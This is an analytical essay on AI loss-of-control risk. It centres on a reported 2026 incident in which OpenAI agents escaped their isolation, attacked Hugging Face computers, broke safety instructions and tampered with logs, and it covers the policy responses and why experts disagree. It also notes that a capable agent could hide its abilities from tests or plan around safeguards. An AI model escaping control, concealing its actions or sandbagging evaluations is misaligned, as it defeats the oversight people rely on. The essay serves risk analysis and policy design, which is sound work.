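The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. The brief relied on both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory experiment.

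The panel offered two readings. The obvious one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better network security would address the first problem but might not address the second, since a more capable agent could understand the safeguards and plan around them. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief as adding that making such a system better at planning can strengthen the unwanted behaviour.

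The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It said that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones, and it listed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity without recommending any (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*). This caution protects the panel's credibility, but it also means that a government can accept the whole report without changing its estimate of the risk.

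### Whether companies and governments moved closer

After the incident, OpenAI contributed more to safety by delaying training, monitoring its agents more closely and letting outsiders examine transcripts that it could have kept secret. But stated views did not clearly converge. Amodei, who was already worried, called for slower development, while Mark Zuckerberg still doubted that the industry needed to slow down, so the gap between them may have widened.

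On the day the UN panel released its brief, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control" and indicated that an independent supervisory body was needed. Guterres welcomed the declaration and the call for states to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI reaches dangerous capabilities (dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*). The countries must have drafted their text before the brief came out, so the attack and earlier warnings probably influenced them more than the brief did. Only 22 of the UN's 193 members signed, and a declaration requires little of them.

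President Trump's public position barely moved. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he called AI almost entirely good, with "some bad elements" that needed care. He also said that the United States opposed, and would not allow, any global regulation that might control or restrain AI, according to the news agency Interfax-Ukraine. He acknowledged a risk but gave no figure for it and accepted no outside authority.

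### The American and Chinese dialogue

Trump and the Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' statements. They match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government calls it AI.

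The two leading AI powers agreed on this text, and it doesn't depend on the UN panel that one of them opposes. But the governments had not said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who called this the real question. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who asked how either side could convince the other that an intrusion by stray agents was not a deliberate attack.

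The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In his reported remarks, Bessent mentioned neither a working hotline nor an exchange of testing methods.

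According to the Chinese state news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). That aim is broader than the military agreement, and no joint measure yet supports it. The new military agreement extends one from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The UN panel doesn't cover military AI and deserves little credit for the new agreement.

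In the week of the summit, the American government tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Neither government has shown that it will give up a military or commercial advantage because of what its experts have learned about catastrophic risk. The dialogue may still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, which both sides want to avoid whatever they think about extinction.

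### The critics' case

Critics of the panels question who chose the members and what views they already held. Ukraine's complaint about the Russian nominee concerns a conflict of interest, while the United States objects to the UN doing this work at all. Bengio's position raises a further doubt because he chairs one body and co-chairs the other, and in 2023 he signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A sceptical government can reasonably conclude that the two bodies' warnings are not fully independent.

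Defenders of the two bodies can point out that no single member controls a text by 40 people or by 100, and that both bodies publish their disagreements. The members come from every region, and the states that voted for them include governments that agree on little else. So many experts in the field have warned about AI that a panel without any of them would be a strange selection. Published rules on how members settle disputes, which Britain asked for, would be a better safeguard, because outsiders could see whether a dissenter's evidence reached the final text.

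The panels also work more slowly than the technology changes. The UN panel's July report came out a week before the agents rebuilt their message board, and its brief followed two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility. That is faster than the IPCC, which takes years to complete a full assessment, and the panel created its thematic briefs for such events. But OpenAI and Anthropic made their main decisions about the attack before the brief appeared. The panel is more likely to influence governments, which had not settled their response, than companies with better and earlier information.

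The dependence on company data is the most serious weakness. When the panel warned on 1 July that evidence of agents violating instructions was accumulating, OpenAI had some of the best evidence, which one of its teams had seen a month earlier. METR and Redwood could examine only what OpenAI gave them, and the panel then relied partly on their work. If OpenAI had withheld something, both reports could have contained the resulting error.

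A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. He suggested that companies should give investigators the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, and that the law should require it after a serious incident. METR, by contrast, thanked OpenAI for the transcripts and said the inquiry set "an excellent precedent" for future incidents (Forlini).

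Both can be right, since the access was unusually good for a voluntary arrangement but much weaker than a legal power to demand documents. Hugging Face also provided a partial check on OpenAI's account. It had published its own account on 29 July, with code and evidence from its servers, so OpenAI could not easily have misdescribed the attack on those machines. But no outside victim had records of what OpenAI's staff had seen in May.

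## Why disagreement persists when the evidence is shared

Anyone can now read the reports on the Hugging Face attack, yet the stated views of companies and governments have hardly moved closer together. Two honest people who reason correctly can study the same reports and end up further apart than they began, so continued disagreement doesn't show that one side is dishonest or biased.

### When honest people should agree

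In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot disagree if their estimates are common knowledge. This means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

The theorem works because another person's estimate is itself evidence. Suppose A and B both start by putting the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%. A reads a confidential report that is three times as likely to exist if AI is dangerous as if it is not, and moves to 13.6%. B reads a different report that is half as likely to exist if AI is dangerous, and moves to 2.6%. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. If the reports are independent, both move to 7.3% without sharing the reports.

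Several of the theorem's premises fail for AI risk:

- People don't start from the same probabilities. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom and his colleagues single out this assumption as problematic. No record of past AI catastrophes exists from which everyone could take a common starting figure.
- Estimates are not common knowledge. A company that suspects its rival of strategic optimism learns little from the rival's stated 1%.
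- People don't trust one another's reasoning. If B thinks that A overreacts to every warning, A's 8% tells B almost nothing.

### One incident, two readings

Publishing all the evidence would not end disagreement if people interpreted it differently. Suppose A puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 8% and B puts it at 2%, and an AI agent breaks out of its test environment before its developer stops it.

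A thinks such an incident is three times as likely in a world where AI is dangerous, because safe systems seldom try to escape. B thinks it is twice as likely in a world where AI is safe, because in a dangerous world the developer would have failed to stop the agent. Each multiplies the odds of danger by their own likelihood ratio:

A: 8/92 × 3 = 24/92, or about 21%

B: 2/98 × 1/2 = 1/98, or about 1%

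The gap grows from 6 percentage points to about 20, although A and B saw the same event and followed the same rule. The table extends the example to further independent incidents and also shows what B would think if it interpreted them as A does.

| Incidents | A | B, using A's reading | B, using its own reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 21% | 6% | 1% |
| 2 | 44% | 16% | 0.5% |
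| 3 | 70% | 36% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 95% | 83% | 0.06% |

Even when governments interpret incidents the same way, the gap between their estimates widens for the first three incidents and then closes. Governments that compared estimates after one or two incidents might think discussion had failed when they were on the way to agreement. When they interpret incidents differently, every incident makes both sides more confident that they were right.

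### Why more data may not settle it

Whether shared evidence brings people to agree depends on how sure they are about which way it points, as Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz showed in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (2006). If two people are both certain that a warning sign is more common when there is danger, they will eventually agree about the danger, even if they disagree about how much more common the sign is. If each thinks the sign might be more common when there is no danger, they may still disagree after unlimited evidence. This qualifies the standard view in economics that enough shared evidence brings people together wherever they start.

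Suppose that evaluators test thousands of AI models and an alarm sounds in 70% of the tests. A and B both think there is a 90% chance that the alarm works, meaning that it sounds in 70% of tests if AI is dangerous and 30% if AI is safe. They give a 10% chance to the reverse, for instance because the alarm mostly picks up models playing along with an obvious test. The result then favours danger by 9 to 1. A's estimate of the chance that AI is dangerous rises from 8% to 44%, and B's rises from 2% to 16%. More tests would not change these estimates, because they would only confirm the 70% rate. If B gave the two possibilities equal chances, its estimate would stay at 2%.

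By then, A and B would agree on how often the alarm will sound next year, but they would still disagree about whether AI is dangerous, and their decisions depend on that question.

A very large number of warnings can weaken the case for danger. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (2016) gives the example of a search for nuclear residue. Residue at three sites in a country would be strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, but residue at every site would suggest a faulty detector. Similarly, if every AI model failed a test for deception, some observers would begin to doubt the test.

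Acemoglu and his colleagues also asked whether people still disagree when they are almost certain how to read the evidence. They found that people whose doubts follow a bell curve attribute an unexpected result to chance and end up agreeing. People who leave more room for large surprises may instead reconsider what the evidence means and keep disagreeing. In the 2016 version, beliefs can also stay close for a long time before separating again, so agreement may not last.

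People who expect to read evidence differently may do better to act before it arrives. In one of the economists' examples, two players with identical interests must each choose between two policies. If they think there is a 60% chance that the first policy is the right one, both choose it and expect a payoff of 1.2. Waiting for evidence that both would read the same way would raise their expected payoff to 1.6. But if they expect the evidence to convince them of opposite things, they expect to choose different policies and earn only 0.5.

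The political scientist John Bullock argues that even perfect reasoners may not come to agree as they learn, so disagreement between partisans is never clear evidence of bias. If a sceptic's estimate of AI risk falls after an incident, the belief may be motivated, but the fall alone doesn't show that.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether argument brings people's views on AI risk closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts on particular dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The tournament had four stages, and the institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

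The experts and superforecasters hardly changed each other's minds about AI. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI-written summaries, puts the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The two groups often agreed about AI's near future, much as A and B could agree about next year's alarms. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the organisers had hoped sharing knowledge would produce a consensus.

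Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, suggested that the gap had an innocent explanation, since many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction and had to consider them alongside a dozen other questions. If he was right, a longer discussion of AI alone should have narrowed the gap.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes such a discussion, which the institute held in April and May 2023 with 22 people whose views were far apart. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

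Over eight weeks, the sceptical and concerned participants read, wrote forecasts and debated online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. An "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
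|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe through AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group moved by five points, but persuasion did not account for all of the change. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

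Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against Alexander's explanation, since the participants had worked hard and could summarise each other's arguments well. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's account was less sure, pointing out that the sceptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

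The researchers chose the participants because they disagreed, so the study cannot show how wide the gap is among experts in general. It is not unusual for such exercises to end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars about joint projects with their opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and about 41% said it was complicated.

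### The thousand-year forecasts

The two groups disagreed much less when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including extinction, a halving of the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) concludes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within that time.

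The question changed both the time span and the definition, so nobody can tell which did more to close the gap. The longer period alone can't explain it, because the sceptics' 0.12% risk by 2100, continued at the same yearly rate, would reach only about 1.5% after a thousand years. So their 30% must come mostly from dangers they expect later or from harms short of extinction.

Some sceptics objected to being treated as unconcerned. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Even an estimate that low can justify precautions when the losses to everyone are counted.

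### Questions that would change minds

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates most. Nearly all would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said such a demonstration would raise their estimates. The concerned participants would worry less if years passed without one.

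Even so, the researchers calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair. They illustrate why with two imaginary participants:

- A concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. The estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't.
- A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some alarming event. The estimate would rise to 3.4% if it happened and fall to 0.4% if it didn't.

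Each person's estimate is already the expected average of the estimates they might reach later, and each thinks the news that would move them most is unlikely. The alarming event would more than triple the sceptic's estimate but still leave it far below 25%.

The groups also wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned participants were about research on making AI follow human intentions, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. A government that funded only the research most informative to the concerned group might therefore not change the sceptics' minds. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI's abilities hardly mattered to either group.

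In the Hugging Face attack, agents escaped their isolation and took over other computers, which partly answers the question about METR. METR's inquiry examined what the agents did and why, but it did not test whether they could keep copies of themselves running while people tried to shut them down.

### Faster progress than either group expected

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

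| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This counts against the sceptics' habit of assuming that the world changes slowly, but it doesn't show that the higher risk estimates were right. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, where change was slow. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple forecast of no change.

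Participants who had been more accurate in the short run did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, so nobody can yet use the tournament's results to decide whose figure for 2100 to trust. More answers will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has declared that human-level AI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

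In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a regular panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. In one early result, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. Readers could mistake this for a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the institute restored the original wording after criticism, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The institute's spring 2026 question, about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, covers far more outcomes than the 2023 definition, so comparing the answers would be weak evidence of whether opinion has moved.

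### Whether sceptics know the safety arguments

Sceptics may not have heard the case for concern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. The respondents fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off and those who saw it as an agent that may resist control.

Respondents who knew less about safety research tended to worry less. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would also want to preserve itself and gain resources. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The 21% reported in the abstract as having heard of it is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Among respondents familiar with methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% thought that people could always turn off a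 misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field concludes that unfamiliarity with AI safety ideas may explain scepticism better than real disagreement does, but his data are too weak to establish this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. About one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

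Field ran a better test by giving each respondent one of four short passages at random. Three warned about advanced technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. None produced a significant change of opinion. With only 87 people divided among the four passages, the survey could have missed a modest effect, and a few minutes of reading may be too little to change many minds. But the sceptics in the 2023 study had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and did not change their views either. Ignorance of the arguments may explain some doubt among AI researchers in general, but it can't explain doubt among people who have studied them.

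### Four sources of disagreement

These studies point to four causes of lasting disagreement, and different remedies suit each of them.

The sceptics of 2023 began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants began from the extinctions that followed when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. New facts about AI can change both groups' views, but they don't show which history is the better guide. A commenter on the institute's account added that people who predict a break with the past have to give longer arguments than people who don't, and another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

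A's and B's beliefs diverged because they gave the same incident different likelihood ratios. They could resolve some of this disagreement by finding out why an agent tried to escape and how close it came to succeeding.

**Definitions and time spans.** Differences in wording alone can create a gap between estimates, so the insiders' published estimates can't be compared directly. A single number can also hide how much is unknown. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. Someone asked how confident they are of rolling a star could answer 1/6, while someone asked how plausible a star is could answer 4/6. Two experts with the same knowledge of AI might report 2% and 40% for similar reasons. If both gave the lowest and highest figures the evidence allows, readers could see that they agreed.

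**Group identity.** In the 2023 study, one of the most informative questions for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants mostly treated their peers' views as information, which is sensible when those peers are well informed. But if each camp waits for its own members to change their minds first, both may keep their current views. Field also notes that people in online debates have begun to use "doomer" and "accelerationist" as insults, which makes changing sides harder.

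### AI as a normal technology

The most developed case for low risk is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also wrote the essay arguing that extinction probabilities are too unreliable for policy. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge.

They distinguish what AI can do in a test from what people let it do. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to rebuild them around the new machines. Hospitals, banks and armies have good reason to move slowly, since mistakes can do serious harm and somebody is liable for them. A system that misbehaves should therefore fail in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. Access controls, monitoring and audits can also limit the damage without solving the problem of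 AI's goals, and defenders can use AI too. The sceptics of 2023 added that killing every human would remain physically difficult and that many tasks would still need people.

The case for high risk disputes that argument's assumption that AI needs human permission. If training gives an agent goals that nobody intended, the agent has reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources, whatever those goals are. It doesn't need an employer to adopt it if it can break into computers by itself, as OpenAI's agents did. Early failures help only if developers notice them and fix the cause, and a more capable agent may learn to hide its misconduct. If AI systems also build their successors, developers have less time to correct problems. Many people who fear catastrophe also expect rivalry between companies and countries to push people into handing over power before they are ready.

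Both accounts fit the Hugging Face attack. A supporter of the normal-technology view can say that careless security let the agents out, that people stopped them and that companies then tightened their precautions. A worried reader can say that the agents ignored their restrictions, tampered with logs and went unnoticed for days. They disagree about whether better precautions will keep pace with more capable agents, and later results can test that.

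### Results that would separate the two views

The table lists predictions that follow from the two arguments, although neither side has formally committed itself to them.

| What to observe | If AI is a normal technology | If the risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of whether agents can copy themselves, gain resources and resist shutdown | Ordinary security keeps stopping them | They succeed more often, even against strong security |
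| Serious breaches of instructions per million tasks | The rate falls as developers learn from failures | The rate stays level or rises with capability |
| Faults that developers have repaired | They seldom return in later models | They return in forms that are harder to detect |
| Breaches that monitoring misses and investigators find later | Their share shrinks | Their share grows |
| Time between major advances in AI | It settles down as experiments and computing power become the limit | It keeps shrinking as AI does more of the research |
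| Control of important decisions | People extend it slowly and withdraw it after failures | People extend it quickly and leave it in place after failures |

The second row uses a rate because growing use would produce more incidents even if each agent became safer, so a count would not distinguish the two views. The figures would have to come from outside evaluators or from companies that report in the same way every year, since a developer could lower its published rate by looking less closely. Further gains in AI's abilities would not do much to distinguish the views either, because both groups in the 2023 study already gave about a 90% chance to very capable AI by 2100.

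These observations would still not settle the disagreement if each side decided what a result meant after seeing it. A and B could avoid that by writing down beforehand how likely they think each result is if AI is dangerous and how likely if it is safe. If B had written that a break-out was 20% likely if AI is dangerous and 40% likely if it is safe, A could have challenged those numbers before any break-out happened. B would also have had to say which results would raise its estimate of the danger, such as a break-out that went unnoticed for a week. After each result, an evaluator could use both sets of numbers to work out how far each side's estimate should move.

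## Agreements that do not need a shared estimate

Before a test, A and B could also agree on what each possible result would require them to do. In such a state-contingent agreement, duties depend on later, observable events, and two actors can sign it while expecting opposite outcomes.

Suppose that A and B each promise to spend 20 on safety if outside evaluators find that an AI agent can copy itself and resist shutdown. A thinks such a finding has a 60% chance and B thinks it has a 5% chance, so B expects to pay 1, while A expects B to pay 12. Suppose also that each 20 spent is worth 18 to A and 18 to B if evaluators make the finding, and nothing otherwise. Neither would spend 20 alone for a benefit of 18, but if both spend, each pays 20 for a benefit of 36.

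| Agreement | What A expects to gain | What B expects to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both spend 20 now | 1.6 | −18.2 |
| Both spend 20 only after the finding | 9.6 | 0.8 |

B would refuse to spend now, but it can accept the conditional promise because it doubts that it will ever have to pay.

Once the finding arrives, B could save 20 by breaking its promise and would lose only 18, so the agreement needs a penalty, or a deposit that B pays when it signs. The figures hold only if spending is as effective after the finding as before it. If late spending were only half as effective, each actor would pay 20 for protection worth 18, and neither would sign.

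### A carbon tax tied to temperature

McKitrick's *Calling the Carbon Bluff* (2007) proposed an agreement of this kind for climate policy. It would tax carbon emissions at a rate that follows the temperature of the tropical troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere over the tropics. McKitrick, a Canadian economist, chose this temperature because climate models predicted that greenhouse gases would warm the region early and strongly, and that other influences on the climate would not.

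The tax would be $20 per tonne for each degree Celsius by which the region's three-year average temperature exceeded its 1979–1998 level. Two research teams that analysed satellite data put the excess at 0.18°C and 0.29°C, and the average of the two gives a starting tax of about $4.70. The IPCC's forecasts implied warming of 0.2–1.2°C per decade there, which would add $4 to $24 to the tax every ten years. A sceptic who thought the region would warm by 0.08°C, as it had in the previous decade, would expect the tax to rise by only $1.60.

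McKitrick argued that both sides should therefore like the tax, and that only insincere people would lose from it. A strategic optimist, who privately expected rapid warming, would expect a high tax. A strategic pessimist, who used climate forecasts to justify rules he wanted for other reasons, would expect the tax to disappoint him. McKitrick said openly that he thought the right rate was zero and that the tax would end up there.

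McKitrick and Lee (2017), in *Forming a Majority Coalition for Carbon Taxes under a State-Contingent Updating Rule*, model how people would vote on an adjustable carbon tax. In the model, wider disagreement about future warming weakens support for a fixed tax, but a majority supports the adjustable tax however much voters disagree. The adjustable tax is also somewhat protected against voters who misstate their beliefs.

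An invented example shows why disagreement reduces support for a fixed tax. Suppose five voters think the right tax is $15, $20, $25, $30 and $35, and each prefers a tax to none if it is less than twice the rate they think right. All five would vote for a fixed tax of $25. If they thought the right rates were $0, $5, $10, $40 and $70, the average would still be $25, but only the last two would vote for a $25 tax. Under a rule that adjusts the tax to the evidence, each voter expects the tax to end up near the rate they favour.

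### Whether a low starting rate comes too late

Voters still have to agree on where the tax starts. In a post for the energy blog MasterResource, the economist Robert Murphy argued that sceptics would accept only a low starting rate, and that people who feared a catastrophe would then insist on steep increases at the first sign of warming. But temperatures vary naturally, so a rule with steep increases could impose a heavy tax after a chance warm spell, while one with small increases could leave the tax far too low for years if natural cooling hid the trend.

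McKitrick replied that a moving average would smooth out chance variation, and that no policy can use information before it exists. He also denied that the tax would be backward-looking. Someone building a pulp mill cares about the tax over the next 20 years, he argued, so a company that expected warming would cut its emissions before the tax rose.

Murphy (2010), in *When Murphy Debates McKitrick, the Temperature Rises*, answered with the reverse proposal, a tax that would start at $100 a tonne and drop by 1% for every 1% that warming fell short of the models' forecasts. A confident sceptic should welcome this tax too, because he would expect it to shrink. Few would, since they would have to pay $100 a tonne while they waited. Murphy concluded that honest people on either side could reject a rule that required them to give up their own view at the start, so a refusal doesn't prove insincerity.

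McKitrick's reply about investors has a further weakness. Companies prepare for a future tax only if they believe that warming will come and that later governments will keep the rule, so if most are sceptics, they will carry on as before. An AI developer that doubts a danger threshold will ever be crossed has a similar reason not to hire evaluators or design safeguards, and it may not have them when it needs them.

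For AI, the starting rule could either let a developer release a system until tests show danger or make the developer hold it back until tests show it is safe. A would prefer the strict rule and B the permissive one, for the same reasons that they disagree about the risk. They might still agree to pay for the tests from the start, because tests cost far less than a delay and no trigger works without them.

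### If-then commitments by AI developers

Some AI companies already make if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a stated level of capability, the company will add stated safeguards or stop. Anthropic's former pledge to pause training was one. An if-then commitment is a state-contingent agreement with only one party, which creates two problems.

One problem is that the company decides whether it has met the condition. Even honest measurements can disagree. Two satellite records of the same atmosphere would have set McKitrick's tax at $3.60 and $5.80. AI evaluations leave much more room for choice, including how hard the testers try to bring out a dangerous capability, and the company running the tests loses money if they find one.

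A company's own pledge doesn't require anyone else to act, which was the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge. The company could have kept a narrower promise to pause if its models crossed the threshold and outside evaluators confirmed that its main rivals had stopped too. That would have protected it from being the only company to pause, but any one rival could have blocked the pause by refusing to stop.

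The signal must also come before the harm. The Register (2013) describes a debate in which Chris Rapley, a former head of the British Antarctic Survey, asked why the carbon tax shouldn't follow the temperature of the oceans, which absorb 90% of the extra energy. McKitrick thought the oceans might respond too slowly. A late signal is a more serious problem for AI. OpenAI's alarm went off only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A capable agent might also pass a test by hiding what it can do. The trigger therefore has to come well before a system becomes dangerous, and B will object that this forces developers to spend money on harmless systems.

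Computing power is the simplest early trigger, and several laws use it. A developer knows before training how many calculations a model will need, and outsiders can check this more easily than a model's intentions. But computing power is only loosely related to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less of it.

Better measurement can also be dangerous in a race. Tan argues that reliable monitoring would calm rivals while both were far from a launch, because each could see that it had time. Near the end, however, an actor that saw its rival about to launch might launch an unfinished system first. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize.

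### Paying a sceptic to take part

A worried actor can also pay a sceptic to contribute, without persuading it that the risk is high. In the weakest-link example, B's low valuation keeps both actors at ln 2 of safety work. If both moved to ln 5, A would gain 1.48 and B would lose 0.32.

Any payment between those two figures makes both better off. If A pays B 0.5, A's net gain is 0.98 and B's is 0.18, although B still believes the extra work isn't worth doing. The Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries worked on a similar principle.

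However, payments give actors a reason to understate the danger they see. If B persuaded A that it saw no danger, it could plausibly threaten to do nothing, and A would have to cover the full cost of B's work, 1.61, which is about five times B's true loss from taking part. A could limit this by offering everyone a fixed price for each verified improvement, but it would then pay some actors for work they would have done anyway.

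Payments are also expensive when there are many sceptics. If a hundred actors like B had to raise their security, compensating them would cost about 32, more than A's gain of 1.48. Several worried governments would have to share the cost, and each would have a reason to leave the payments to the others. A government is unlikely to pay a military rival. Free security tools or shared testing equipment would be easier to offer than money, as long as they didn't also improve the rival's AI.

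### Agreeing on measures for different reasons

People can sometimes agree on an action without agreeing on why it is right. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how lawyers and judges do this by settling on an outcome and a narrow explanation for it, and leaving the deeper principle open. If they disagree about something abstract, they move to a more particular question. For example, two judges might agree that an employer must reinstate a worker, although one cares about fairness and the other about efficient workplaces.

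In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea to AI policy, aiming to unite people who worry about present harms, such as discrimination, with people who worry about far more advanced systems. They suggest such agreements when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. Both groups might support rules against AI-enabled disinformation, limits on military uses, or caution about publishing research that criminals could misuse.

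Everyone in both groups thinks AI needs some rules, so a sceptic who sees little need for any is a harder case. The table applies the idea to three safety measures.

| Measure | Why a worried actor wants it | Why a sceptic may want it | Where they will disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | To find dangers that a developer has missed or hidden | To win customers' trust, or to show that the fears are exaggerated | What a failed audit should lead to |
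| Incident reports | To get early warning of a catastrophe | To learn from other companies' faults and prevent fraud or hacking | Which near misses count |
| Protection against theft | To keep dangerous models from reckless users | To protect trade secrets and a country's technical lead | Whether to defend against criminals or foreign intelligence agencies |

Incident reporting is the measure that both sides of the disagreement over catastrophic risk have the strongest reason to support. The case for AI as a normal technology depends on people noticing failures in minor jobs before they trust a system with important ones, so anyone who accepts it has a reason to want those failures reported.

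A sceptic will also do only as much as its own reasons justify. A company that wants to protect its trade secrets will stop adding security when the extra cost exceeds the value of the secrets, and its security may then be far too weak to stop a foreign intelligence agency. The table leaves out a long halt to development because hardly any sceptic would want one for reasons other than catastrophic risk.

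Stix and Maas acknowledge three drawbacks:

- The agreement can break down suddenly, because nobody has established how far it goes. If a fall in cybercrime satisfied the sceptics, they might stop supporting the reports just as agents became more capable.
- It is a stopgap. People who settle early on one policy may abandon a discussion that would have led them both to a better one.
- It may be too vague to require anything. An agreement that developers should act responsibly can hide every disagreement that matters, so Stix and Maas recommend agreeing on concrete actions.

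Sunstein (2007) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that agreeing on abstractions such as free speech can help people write a constitution together. Courts later decide what the constitution's words require, but most agreements about AI have no courts to do this.

### Liability, insurance and deposits

A sceptical company that faces liability for accidents still relies on its own estimate of how likely they are. If it puts the chance of a $1 billion accident at 0.1%, it will spend no more than $1 million to avoid the damages. If insurance is compulsory, the insurer sets the premium using its own estimate instead, and it may offer a discount for better precautions. But the insurer may be wrong too, and it can't cover the largest disasters.

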